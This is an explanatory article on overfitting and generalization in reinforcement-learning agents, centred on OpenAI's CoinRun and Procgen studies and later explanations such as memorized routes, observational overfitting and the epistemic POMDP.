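IMPALA-CNN, the deeper network, did better than Nature-CNN on new levels with every training set except the smallest, which had 100 levels. There the two scored about the same, with 66.6 percent for IMPALA-CNN and 66.8 percent for Nature-CNN, although *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* states that IMPALA-CNN did better "across all training sets." With so few levels, either network could reach a nearly perfect training score without learning to play new ones.

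The researchers also tried a larger version, IMPALA-Large, with twice as many channels in each layer and five residual blocks instead of three. It generalized even better, but still larger networks gave diminishing returns and took much longer to train.

IMPALA-CNN did better than Nature-CNN on new levels. It also fitted its training levels better on every set except the smallest, where the two were about equal. These results were surprising because a more powerful network might be expected to memorize more and generalize worse. One possible reason is that a deeper network can recognize an enemy or a ledge more reliably in an unfamiliar setting, but the experiment compared only the networks' scores and did not test what they had learned to recognize.

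Later work suggests that a network's arrangement matters as well as its size. In IMPALA-CNN, the last convolutional layer produces small maps of where patterns appear in the image. The network flattens these maps into one long list of numbers for another layer, which holds about 84 percent of the network's adjustable values. Trumpp and colleagues replaced each map with its average. Their largest network scored 17 percent higher than IMPALA-CNN on unseen levels across the Procgen games, with 35 percent fewer adjustable values. Averaging discards where in the image a pattern appeared, which the researchers think makes the network less sensitive to an object's exact position. They saw the largest gains in games where the view is not centered on the player.

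### Trying to prevent memorization

The OpenAI researchers chose a fixed set of 500 levels for further experiments and invited others to use the same set. With 500 levels, IMPALA-CNN had a gap of about 19 points, large enough to show an improvement. They used these levels to test regularization, which means changing the training to make it harder for a network to memorize its examples. Regularization was routine in image recognition but rare in reinforcement learning, where researchers trained and tested agents on the same levels and so had no gap to reduce.

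The simplest method they tried was L2 regularization, which penalizes large values in the network and so favors simpler solutions. Dropout switches off random units in the network at each training step, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. Both noticeably narrowed the gap, but L2 regularization narrowed it more. Dropout worked best when it switched off 10 percent of the units. Dropout also slowed learning, so the researchers trained those agents for 512 million timesteps, twice the usual amount.

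Data augmentation alters the training images without changing what the agent should do. The researchers covered random rectangles of each image with random colors, a variant of Cutout. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside the network according to their average and spread in the current batch of data. Each of these methods clearly improved the test score.

Adding randomness helped more than any of the other methods. The researchers either had the game sometimes replace the agent's chosen action with a random one, or increased PPO's entropy bonus, an extra term in its objective that rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. Both approaches gave similar improvements. Randomness probably helps because an agent can't rely on a memorized sequence of button presses if it keeps ending up in slightly different positions.

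Earlier work had found less benefit from randomness. Sticky actions had ruined the Brute's scores on Atari, but in a study of agents trained on mazes, sticky actions and random starting positions often failed to prevent memorization. The OpenAI researchers expected the benefit to vary widely between games and to be smaller in games that already involve a lot of chance. The comparison with the other methods is also slightly uneven, because agents with added randomness trained for 512 million timesteps, while those with L2 regularization trained for 256 million.

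An agent trained with data augmentation, batch normalization and L2 regularization together did only slightly better than one trained with any of them alone. The researchers thought the three methods might address similar causes of overfitting. They had little success adding randomness to the combination, and did not know why.

### Two later tests of these methods

Even the small gain from combining methods is uncertain. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019) describes a new test in which agents trained on the same 500 levels and were scored only on new levels of the highest difficulty. Agents trained with data augmentation and a form of L2 regularization did worse when the researchers added batch normalization or dropout. Batch normalization lowered the score most, although OpenAI's best combination had included it.

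The researchers proposed an explanation specific to reinforcement learning. An agent produces its own training data by playing, while an image-recognition network learns from a fixed set of photographs. Dropout and batch normalization add noise to the output of the agent's network. If the noise makes the agent walk into an enemy, the episode ends early and the agent learns nothing about the rest of the level. Noise also makes PPO's updates less reliable. The researchers got better results when they switched the noise off during play and used it only in part of the learning step. Techniques that work for image recognition may therefore need to be adapted for reinforcement learning.

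In all of these tests, the new levels looked like the training levels because both used the same set of backgrounds and characters. Lee and colleagues tested changes in appearance as well. They first trained agents on a single CoinRun level for 100 million timesteps, then changed only the style of the background, so the same actions would still have completed the level. Plain PPO's success rate fell from 100 percent to 34.6 percent.

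Regularization hardly improved the success rate against new backgrounds, which was 34.1 percent with L2 regularization, 31.5 percent with batch normalization and 25.3 percent with dropout. OpenAI's version of Cutout raised it to 41.9 percent. Lee and colleagues reached 78.1 percent by passing the training images through a randomly chosen filter that distorted colors and textures. In a larger test, they trained agents on 500 levels that used half of the available visual themes and tested them on 1,000 levels with the other half. The success rate was 39.8 percent with Cutout and 58.7 percent with their method.

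OpenAI's test scores therefore measure how well agents handle new arrangements of familiar parts, not unfamiliar levels in general. An agent that scores well may still fail when someone redraws the background.

### CoinRun-Platforms and RandomMazes

The researchers repeated the main experiment on two other games to check that overfitting was not specific to CoinRun. Both games require an agent to explore and remember where it has been, so the agents used IMPALA-CNN with an LSTM, which carries information from one timestep to the next.

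CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins over the platforms of a larger level, so the agent sometimes has to backtrack. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. Monsters patrol the level, and the episode ends if the agent dies, runs out of time or finds every coin. The game is much harder than CoinRun. The agents trained for 2 billion timesteps and were still improving at the end. With an unlimited supply of levels, agents needed about 6 billion timesteps to reach an average score of 20, which the researchers considered close to the best possible.

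| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on test levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

An agent trained on 100 levels scored more than six times as high on those levels as on new ones. With 6,400 training levels, this gap almost disappeared, but the score on new levels was still about 40 percent higher with an unlimited supply. A small gap therefore didn't show that the agent had trained on enough levels. The training score also rose beyond 6,400 levels, an effect OpenAI later studied in the Procgen games.

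RandomMazes looks much simpler. Each level is a square maze between 3 and 25 cells on a side, and the agent has 500 timesteps to reach the goal. It sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it, so in a large maze it has to search. The scores are again percentages of levels solved.

| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on test levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 24.0 |
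| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 15.2 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 11.7 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.9 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.0 |

With 16,000 training levels, IMPALA-CNN had practically no generalization gap in CoinRun, but the maze agents still had a gap of almost 12 points. It closed only near 128,000 levels. RandomMazes is therefore a much better example than CoinRun for the claim about overfitting at 16,000 levels.

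The number of levels an agent needs evidently doesn't depend on how complicated a game looks. The researchers tried smaller images, since a maze contains so little detail, and found about as much overfitting. They suspected the memory component was the cause, because having to store and recall past experience creates a problem that doesn't arise in CoinRun. The two games also differ in how much a memorized solution helps. In CoinRun, jumping over enemies is a skill an agent can use on both old and new levels. An agent can memorize the way to the goal in a maze it has practiced on, but in a new maze it has to search systematically and keep track of dead ends. With enough mazes, the agents did learn to search, and they solved more than 99 percent of new ones.

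## Procgen and the same test across sixteen games

In OpenAI's CoinRun study, agents had to train on a few thousand levels to play new ones well in CoinRun, but on more than a hundred thousand in RandomMazes. Results from one game weren't enough to tell how many levels agents need in general. On December 3, 2019, OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. In the announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), OpenAI wrote that CoinRun was probably not representative of the many challenges that agents face.

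The Atari suite had the opposite weakness. Its games differ a great deal from one another, but an agent meets nearly the same situations each time it plays one. OpenAI wanted about as much variety between games as Atari offers, with too many levels in each game for an agent to memorize.

### The games

| Game | What the player does |
|---|---|
| CoinRun | Runs and jumps past saws, enemies and pits to reach a coin |
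| Ninja | Jumps between narrow ledges and clears bombs with throwing stars |
| Climber | Climbs platforms to collect stars while avoiding flying monsters |
| Jumper | Searches an open world for a carrot, with a compass that points to it |
| Maze | Finds a piece of cheese in a maze |
| Heist | Collects colored keys in a maze to unlock the way to a gem |
| CaveFlyer | Steers a spaceship through caves to a friendly ship |
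| Miner | Digs for diamonds without being crushed by boulders |
| Chaser | Collects orbs while enemies give chase, as in *Ms. Pac-Man* |
| Leaper | Crosses busy roads and a river, as in *Frogger* |
| BigFish | Eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones |
| Dodgeball | Throws balls at enemies in a walled room and dodges theirs |
| FruitBot | Steers through gaps in walls, collecting fruit and avoiding other objects |
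| StarPilot | Shoots enemies and dodges their fire in a scrolling sky |
| BossFight | Dodges a large starship's attacks until its shields go down |
| Plunder | Sinks enemy ships and spares friendly ones |

In every game, a generator controls the level's contents and appearance. In Maze, it creates a new maze between 3 and 25 cells on a side. BigFish has almost no layout, so the generator sets when and where each fish appears. OpenAI designed the generators to make every level solvable and believes that more than 99 percent of levels are.

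All 16 games show the agent a color image of 64 by 64 pixels and accept the same 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. Most of the challenge is recognizing objects and reacting to them, as in Atari games. The researchers designed the games so that agents need little memory, and agents with a memory did about as well as those without one. The games run at thousands of timesteps per second on a single processor core and can run more than four times as fast as Gym Retro, according to the *Procgen Benchmark* download page on PyPI.

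Each game has an easy and a hard setting. The setting changes the mix of levels, but both mixes range widely in difficulty. CoinRun became harder in Procgen because OpenAI removed the two small squares that had shown the character's speed, so its Procgen scores are not comparable with those from the original game.

### Training and scoring

Researchers can use Procgen to measure sample efficiency (how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience) and generalization. To measure sample efficiency, they train the agent on an unlimited supply of levels. To measure generalization, they train it on a fixed set of 500 levels, then test it on new ones without further training.

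In both tests, the researchers trained agents with PPO for 200 million timesteps. Each game took about 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), plus 60 hours of ordinary processor time, so training once on all sixteen games takes about 384 GPU-hours. For researchers with less computing power, OpenAI recommends the easy setting with 200 training levels and 25 million timesteps, which takes about 3 GPU-hours per game. Researchers still use this setting, for example in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

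Games award points on different scales, so the researchers convert each score before averaging across games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* defines the normalized score as

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

where $R$ is the agent's average score in a game. $R_{\min}$ is the score of an agent that trained without being able to see the screen. $R_{\max}$ is usually the highest possible score. In StarPilot and FruitBot, where the practical maximum isn't obvious, the researchers used the score that PPO reached after 8 billion timesteps.

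In the easy version of Maze, $R_{\min}$ is 5 and $R_{\max}$ is 10. The only reward is the cheese, so an agent that can't see still finds it in about half of the mazes. An agent that averages 7.5 points has a normalized score of

$$\frac{7.5 - 5}{10 - 5} = 0.5.$$

It solves three quarters of the mazes, but it is only halfway between playing blind and playing perfectly.

*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that in games such as BigFish and StarPilot, $R_{\max}$ is far above the scores of all the methods it compares, so a large improvement in one of these games hardly changes the normalized average. Results also differ between versions of the same algorithm. In a rerun for *DNA* (2022), PPO averaged 0.49 on the hard setting, compared with 0.58 in an earlier paper. The rerun trained only one agent per game, and the researchers suspected that the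 two groups had set up the games differently. A new method that beats PPO by a few hundredths may therefore not be a real improvement.

### From 100 levels to 100,000

For the main experiment, the researchers generated training sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels for each game. They trained PPO agents on each set for 200 million timesteps, scored them on new levels and repeated everything four times. As in the CoinRun study, the total amount of training was the same for every set, so an agent with 100 levels averaged 2 million timesteps on each, while an agent with 100,000 levels averaged 2,000.

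Agents strongly overfitted to small training sets in almost every game. According to OpenAI's announcement, agents in every game needed 500 to 1,000 training levels before they could generalize to new levels, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 to close the generalization gap.

The two figures describe different points on the same curve. At around 500 to 1,000 training levels, agents begin to generalize to new levels, but they still do much better on the ones they trained on. This gap closes only with more training levels, up to 10,000 in the most demanding games. CoinRun had shown the same progression. OpenAI chose 500 levels for the standard test because generalization begins at around that number, which leaves plenty of room for better training methods to raise the test score.

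### Where agents overfitted most

OpenAI published its results for individual games as graphs. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives exact scores for PPO on the easy setting after 25 million timesteps, tested only on levels not used in training. The normalized scores below use OpenAI's constants.

| Game | Score on training levels | Score on test levels | Normalized, training | Normalized, test |
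|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.9 | 5.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Heist | 8.8 | 2.7 | 0.82 | -0.12 |
| BigFish | 18.1 | 4.3 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| StarPilot | 44.7 | 36.1 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| BossFight | 10.3 | 9.1 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

In Maze, agents solved nearly all the mazes they had practiced on, but in new mazes they did no better than an agent that couldn't see the screen. In Heist, which also takes place in a maze, they did slightly worse than such an agent. More practice on the hard setting did not fix the problem. After 200 million timesteps, PPO averaged 2.7 points on new levels of Maze and 1.2 on Heist, compared with 4 and 2 for an agent that can't see the screen.

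Agents' scores fell much less in StarPilot and BossFight, perhaps because dodging a shot takes the same skill wherever the shot comes from. Chaser's levels also start out as mazes, but the generator removes walls until there are no dead ends. PPO's score there fell only from 8.0 to 6.9, so having to find a route may hurt generalization more than the walls themselves do.

In BigFish, the fish in a given level appear at the same times and places in every attempt, so an agent can benefit from memorizing them. Poor generalization is still harder to explain in this game, since comparing the sizes of two fish seems like a skill that should carry over to any level.

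A game's rank also depends on the setting. In *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020) trained agents on 500 levels per game and listed StarPilot among six games with large generalization gaps.

A small gap can be misleading, as Kirk and colleagues warned. In the easy version of Leaper, PPO's gap was only 0.6 points, but PPO averaged just 7.1 out of 10 on the training levels, so its score had less room to fall. OpenAI noticed that in some games, the gap was small only because agents played badly on both sets of levels. Overfitting was still the usual result, and it has persisted. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes significant differences between PPO's training and test scores in all 16 games.

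### The implicit curriculum

In image recognition, a network's score on its training examples usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. But in many Procgen games, once the training set passed a certain size, the training score rose with the number of levels, even though agents had less time to practice each one.

OpenAI's explanation is that a large set of levels contains an implicit curriculum. Some levels happen to be easy, and an agent soon finds the reward in them by chance. If it has only a few levels, it can memorize what to do in each, but that doesn't help it with the hard levels, where it may never stumble on a reward. With thousands of levels, memorizing each one becomes impractical, so the agent has to learn a skill that works on many of them. It can then use this skill to reach rewards in harder levels and learn more there. Nobody has to put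 the levels in order, because the agent fails at the hard ones until it has learned enough from the easier ones.

An agent must therefore generalize across its training levels before the curriculum can help. This would explain why training scores rise only once the training set exceeds a certain number of levels.

In a further experiment, the researchers picked a single hard level in each of eight games, where random actions would almost never earn a reward. PPO agents trained only on that level scored zero in all eight games after 200 million timesteps, but PPO could learn the same games when trained on the full range of levels. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game notorious for its rare rewards, may be hard for a similar reason, since it has no easier versions for agents to practice on.

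The evidence for the curriculum explanation is indirect. The researchers chose the eight levels for their difficulty and didn't report whether agents trained on many levels could solve those eight. They also didn't remove the easy levels from a large training set, which would have tested the explanation directly.

The effect doesn't always appear, either. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022), PPO's training score in CoinRun fell from 9.7 with 100 levels to 8.0 with 1,000 and 7.5 with 10,000. Each score comes from a single agent that trained for 100 million timesteps, half as long as OpenAI's agents. The agents with more levels may not have had enough time to benefit. Wang and colleagues also found that PPO's performance often dropped at first as they added levels.

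The implicit curriculum is the Procgen study's most encouraging result for OpenAI's 2016 plan, because a wider range of levels helped agents during training. But each agent's levels all came from one game.

### Playing levels in a fixed order

Most video games present their levels in a fixed order, and agents trained on Atari games had usually learned that way. To find out what such agents learn, the researchers changed how Procgen presents its levels.

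The researchers used the easy setting and fixed one sequence of levels for each game. Every episode began on the first level. If the agent completed a level, it moved to the next and kept adding to its score. If it failed, the episode ended. Episodes had no level limit, but the researchers report that agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game.

Scores rose in most of the games during training. The researchers then tested the agents under the same rules but chose the levels at random, and scores collapsed. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the games' levels in general, and OpenAI described the earlier progress as an illusion.

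The fixed order made memorization easy. An agent had to replay the early levels in every episode, so it practiced them far more than any others. Procgen games are also deterministic, so the same actions on the same level always have the same result. The Brute, which replays recorded button presses, could in principle do well under these conditions.

The experiment doesn't prove that the order itself causes overfitting. Agents that rarely get past the 20th level are in effect training on about 20 levels, a fifth of the smallest set in the main experiment, and they might have overfitted just as badly if they had practiced those levels in random order. The conclusion about benchmarks holds either way, because a rising score on a fixed sequence of levels can't show whether an agent is learning the game or only those levels.

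It is less certain how far the result applies to Atari agents. OpenAI described its setup as an approximation of Atari training and did not test any Atari agent on new levels. The earlier sticky-action tests can't show this either, because they left the levels unchanged.

### Wider networks

The CoinRun study found that a deeper network generalized better, and the researchers used Procgen to check this on more games. They compared Nature-CNN with three versions of IMPALA-CNN: the standard one and two with twice and four times as many channels in each layer. Quadrupling the channels gives a network about 16 times as many adjustable values. The researchers lowered the learning rate for the wider networks but kept all other settings the same.

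Wider versions of IMPALA-CNN learned faster from an unlimited supply of levels and scored higher on new levels after training on only 500, though the benefit varied by game. Larger networks also did better on new levels in CoinRun, despite having more capacity to memorize the training levels. Part of the reason may be that they learned to play better in general, since the wider networks also did better when there was no fixed training set to overfit to.

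Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train, although it had done reasonably well on the original CoinRun, which shows how much harder the new games were to learn. The researchers attributed small networks' difficulty to the great variety of Procgen levels. A network that is large enough to learn one fixed version of a game may be too small to learn the game in general.

Extra width doesn't help every algorithm. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes experiments, mainly on Atari games, in which Rainbow agents got worse as researchers widened IMPALA-CNN. OpenAI's experiment used only PPO, so its result may not hold for agents that learn by predicting reward.

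### PPO against Rainbow

The researchers also compared PPO with Rainbow, using the standard IMPALA-CNN for both. With its usual settings, Rainbow barely learned anything. They suspected that the variety of levels was the cause. Each training step adjusts the network using a small sample of experience, and samples from very different levels can produce conflicting adjustments.

To steady the training, they ran eight copies of the algorithm in parallel and averaged the adjustments, which greatly improved Rainbow's performance. They also made Rainbow update less often, with larger batches of experience, to save time.

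Even with these changes, Rainbow did significantly better than PPO in several games but poorly in others, while PPO was much more consistent. The researchers could not explain Rainbow's instability. In the Sonic benchmark, Rainbow had also gained much less than PPO from joint training. Both results suggest that Rainbow learns poorly from many different levels at once, although neither experiment isolated the cause.

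This comparison measured only sample efficiency, with an unlimited supply of training levels, so it doesn't show which algorithm overfits more to a small set of levels. PPO became the usual baseline on Procgen, and OpenAI improved on it with *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020), which learned faster in nearly every game.

### One agent for each game

Procgen's standard test uses a separate agent for each of its 16 games. In the training code that Cobbe and colleagues published, each command specifies a single game. An agent trained on StarPilot never plays BigFish, and the overall score is an average over the 16 agents. Procgen therefore measures whether a training method works in many games, as the Atari suite did, with the important addition of new levels. It doesn't measure whether practice at one game helps an agent with another, so it doesn't test OpenAI's plan for one agent that could play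 anything.

Unlike the Sonic benchmark, the standard Procgen test gives agents no practice on the new levels, so it can't measure how quickly they would learn them.

Because the games share controls and image size, one agent can train on several of them, and other researchers have since tried this. *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a large network trained on recorded play from 12 of the games and tested on the remaining four. The network's scores rose with the number of demonstrations it was given of the new game. That is evidence of some transfer between games, but the network learned from recordings instead of by trial and error, and it needed examples of how to play. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) uses the same division of games, with recordings of PPO agents, and reports negative results on Procgen.

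## Why agents overfit to their training levels, and what they learn instead

In 2018, two groups outside OpenAI also found severe overfitting, one in mazes and the other in small arcade games, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI's games or training methods. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, and more than one may apply to the same agent.

### Mazes with scrambled rewards

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on a simple maze game they designed for the purpose. In its easiest version, the maze is an empty room of nine by nine squares. The agent earns 1 point for each of two objects, loses 1 point for each of two others, and gets 0.1 for a key that ends the episode. If it hasn't taken the key after 200 timesteps, it loses a point. The best possible score is 2.1.

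The researchers trained agents on 10 to 10,000 levels and tested them on new ones. They then repeated the experiment with scrambled rewards: in each training level, every object had a 50 percent chance of having its reward reversed, and these reversals stayed the same whenever the agent returned to the level. A red diamond could add a point in one level and subtract one in another. Because no general rule predicts these rewards, an agent can score well only by recognizing each level and remembering what its objects are worth.

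| Training levels | Ordinary rewards, training | Ordinary rewards, test | Scrambled rewards, training | Scrambled rewards, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | -0.1 | 2.1 | -0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | -0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | -0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | -0.1 |

Agents trained with ordinary rewards all scored perfectly on their training levels, but their test scores ranged from below zero to perfect. When the rewards were scrambled, agents memorized a thousand arbitrary levels almost without error. Networks of this kind can therefore memorize far more levels than the 47 in the Sonic benchmark, although a small maze contains much less to memorize than a Sonic level.

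Agents that could memorize levels still learned the game. The same kind of network that memorized a thousand scrambled levels also played new levels perfectly after training on 10,000 ordinary ones. Larger networks memorized more of the scrambled levels and did about as well as smaller ones on new ordinary levels. OpenAI's results with larger networks in CoinRun and Procgen fit this pattern.

After training on 1,000 levels, convolutional networks also did better on new levels than networks without convolution, scoring 2.0 compared with 1.6. A convolutional network responds to a diamond in much the same way wherever it lies, which suits a game where a diamond's value doesn't depend on its position.

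### Levels made by a generator and levels made by people

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) used simplified versions of four arcade games. Each game came with five human-designed levels, and the researchers wrote a generator to make more. In their version of *Zelda*, the player finds a key and leaves through a door while fighting or avoiding enemies. Each agent described below trained for 60 million timesteps.

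| Training levels | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Hard generated levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 6.97 | -0.45 | -0.53 | 0.07 | -0.58 | 0.51 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 7.17 | 7.20 | 8.17 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| A new generated level every episode | 2.40 | 1.37 | 1.49 | 2.88 | -0.62 | 3.56 |
| None (random actions) | 0.26 | 0.17 | -0.11 | -0.07 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Highest possible score | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |

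An agent trained only on Level 0 played that level nearly perfectly but did worse than random button presses on three of the other four levels. Agents that got a new generated level every episode had no fixed set of levels to memorize and scored about half the maximum on new levels from the same generator. They did much worse on human-designed levels. On Level 4, they scored below zero, while agents trained on only four human-designed levels scored 1.91.

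The difference was starker in *Frogs*, a version of *Frogger*. The researchers started with easy levels, and the generator slowly raised the difficulty as the agent won. The trained agents won 57 percent of hard generated levels but none of the five human-designed ones. One human-designed level starts the player on a row with a river, which generated levels never do, but the researchers couldn't fully explain the failures on the other four. In *Solarfox*, a game about collecting gems under fire, agents did well on both kinds of level.

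Justesen and colleagues described the failures as overfitting to the level generator instead of to particular levels. OpenAI's test levels in CoinRun and Procgen come from the same generators as the training levels, so the test scores can't measure this kind of overfitting.

### Memorized routes

The simplest explanation for overfitting is that an agent memorizes what to do on each training level. The Brute and JERK, the programs that replay recorded button presses, do this without using the screen. An agent with a neural network can memorize more flexibly. Zhang and colleagues showed how by training one on 10 mazes with internal walls and then following it move by move.

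In a maze from its training set, the agent collected everything efficiently. When the researchers added sticky actions, the agent took a little longer but corrected its course and still earned the full reward. When they moved its starting point to a distant part of the same maze, it achieved nothing in the episode. In a new maze, it picked up one object near the start, then bumped into walls in the same corner until time ran out.

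Zhang and colleagues compared what the agent had learned to a "soft" lookup table. The agent had stored the right moves for places on its usual routes, and those moves also worked a step or two to either side. Sticky actions rarely push an agent further off course than that, so DQN could have memorized its routes even though its Atari scores held up under sticky actions.

The researchers chose these examples by hand, but the average scores also show that sticky actions are a poor test for overfitting. Agents trained on 10 levels still scored well on those levels under sticky actions, even though they failed on new levels. In the empty rooms, they scored well even from random starting points.

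Agents trained on many levels with scrambled rewards overfitted differently. They could find their way from an unfamiliar starting point, so they had learned to navigate, but they had memorized which objects to collect.

### Scenery that happens to predict reward

An agent may also learn to respond to the wrong part of the picture. Song and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to study this. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* summarizes their framework, in which every level shares the same underlying game but presents it differently. What the agent sees can be written as

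$$o = h\big(f(s),\ g_\theta(s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the true situation in the game and $f(s)$ is the useful part of the picture, such as the edge of a pit. The decoration, $g_\theta(s)$, changes from level to level, and $h$ combines the two into one image. An agent that jumps whenever a certain cloud appears has come to depend on the decoration.

This is easier with few levels, probably because the scenery alone is then nearly enough to identify a level. CoinRun's 34 backgrounds, six kinds of ground and five characters give 1,020 possible looks if the generator combines them freely. In a set of 100 levels, most would have a unique look. In a set of 16,000, about 16 levels would share each look, and an agent that relied on scenery would often confuse them. The layout of the ground and enemies also helps to identify a level.

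In the most direct test on CoinRun, Lee and colleagues changed the background of a level that PPO had mastered, and the agent then failed about two thirds of the time. However, it had trained on only that level, so it had never seen evidence that the background was irrelevant. The experiment also doesn't show how much backgrounds contribute to the usual generalization gap, since OpenAI's test levels reuse the backgrounds from training.

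In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Amy Zhang (2018) also reported more overfitting when agents learned from natural images, which contain many details irrelevant to the task.

### Value estimates that depend on the level

PPO uses an estimate of future reward to calculate an action's advantage (how much better it turned out than expected), so its network outputs both a policy (the actor) and this estimate (the critic). The two usually share most of the network. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argued in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this sharing can cause overfitting, because estimating future reward requires information that can make the policy worse on new levels.

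Suppose two CoinRun levels open with the same pit, but one takes 100 timesteps to finish and the other takes 300. The best first move is the same in both. The coin is worth 10 points, and with a discount of 0.999 per timestep, the correct value estimates at the start are

$$10 \times 0.999^{100} \approx 9.0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10 \times 0.999^{300} \approx 7.4.$$

The end of the level is not yet on the screen, so the critic can get both numbers right only by recognizing which level this is, perhaps from the color of the sky. Training improves the critic's estimates by making the shared part of the network better at telling levels apart. The actor also receives this information and can come to depend on it. On a new level, the sky's color is no longer useful information, but it may still influence the agent's actions.

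If this is right, separating the actor from the critic should help. Raileanu and Fergus gave each its own network and added two objectives for the actor's network, one that trains it on the advantage and one that discourages it from encoding which level the agent is on. Because the method makes several changes at once, we can't tell from its overall score how much damage comes from sharing a network alone.

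The argument should apply even more strongly to Rainbow, because it chooses actions directly from value estimates. However, OpenAI's comparison of the two algorithms on Procgen did not measure overfitting.

### A new level as a partly hidden problem

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that agents can generalize poorly even if their networks' features are well chosen. An agent can't learn everything about a game from a limited number of levels, so on a new level it will sometimes be wrong about what to do. A good player would allow for this by trying something else when the first attempt fails. Ordinary training doesn't teach an agent to do this, because on the training levels the first attempt nearly always works.

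The paper's main example is a game in which the agent guesses what a photograph of clothing shows. A correct guess ends the episode. If the guess is wrong, the agent loses 1 point and must guess again at the same photograph. After training on a fixed set of photographs, the agent identifies those on its first guess, but it can only estimate how likely each label is for a new photograph.

To see what is at stake, suppose there are three labels, and the agent's evidence makes their probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that an episode stops after 100 guesses. An agent that always gives the likeliest label is right at once 60 percent of the time. The other 40 percent of the time it repeats the same mistake 100 times, so its average number of wrong guesses is

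$$0.4 \times 100 = 40.$$

An agent that works by elimination tries the likeliest label first, then the next likeliest, and so on. It makes no mistakes with probability 0.6, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.1, an average of

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5.$$

Elimination requires the agent to remember its earlier guesses. Without memory, the best it can do is guess at random with suitable odds. If it gives label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and $y$ is correct, it makes $1/\pi(y) - 1$ wrong guesses on average. The quantity to minimize is therefore

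$$\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{1}{\pi(y)} - 1\right)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is correct. Ghosh and colleagues showed that the best choice is to make $\pi(y)$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$. In the example, the agent should guess the three labels about 47, 33 and 19 percent of the time, which gives an average of 1.7 wrong guesses. Compared with guessing in proportion to $p(y)$ itself, this rule tries the unlikely labels more often, because otherwise the agent would take very long to reach them when they are correct.

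The agent has learned the label of every training photograph, so training rewards all of these strategies equally. Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent on the game and tested it on new photographs. It either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until the episode ended. It did worse than two variants with the same training score, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked by elimination.

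The general version treats the agent's ignorance as part of the game. Let $M$ stand for a complete set of rules, covering how the game responds to each action and when it pays a reward. The training levels provide evidence $D$, but many different $M$ are consistent with it, each with a probability $P(M \mid D)$. Before every test episode, imagine that someone draws one $M$ from these possibilities and doesn't tell the agent which. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP. POMDP stands for a partially observed Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in which some relevant facts are hidden. A policy's expected score on new levels is then

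$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its expected score if $M$ is true. The equation holds only if the agent's prior beliefs about the possible rules were correct to begin with.

The best policy for this hidden game can differ from the best policy for every version of it. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so following the map beats looking in every training zoo. But if it misreads more than 5 percent of new maps, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows.

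This theory helps explain why randomness reduced overfitting in CoinRun. An agent that sometimes acts at random is less likely to keep repeating the same mistake. But Ghosh and colleagues also proved that a general-purpose bonus for randomness can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent should be in each situation. In a maze, for example, an agent should explore only where it doesn't know the way.

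The theory also implies that memory should help, but OpenAI found that Procgen agents with memory did about as well as those without. This result is compatible with the theory if agents never learn to use their memory to keep track of what has already failed. Training does little to encourage this, because agents make few mistakes on familiar levels.

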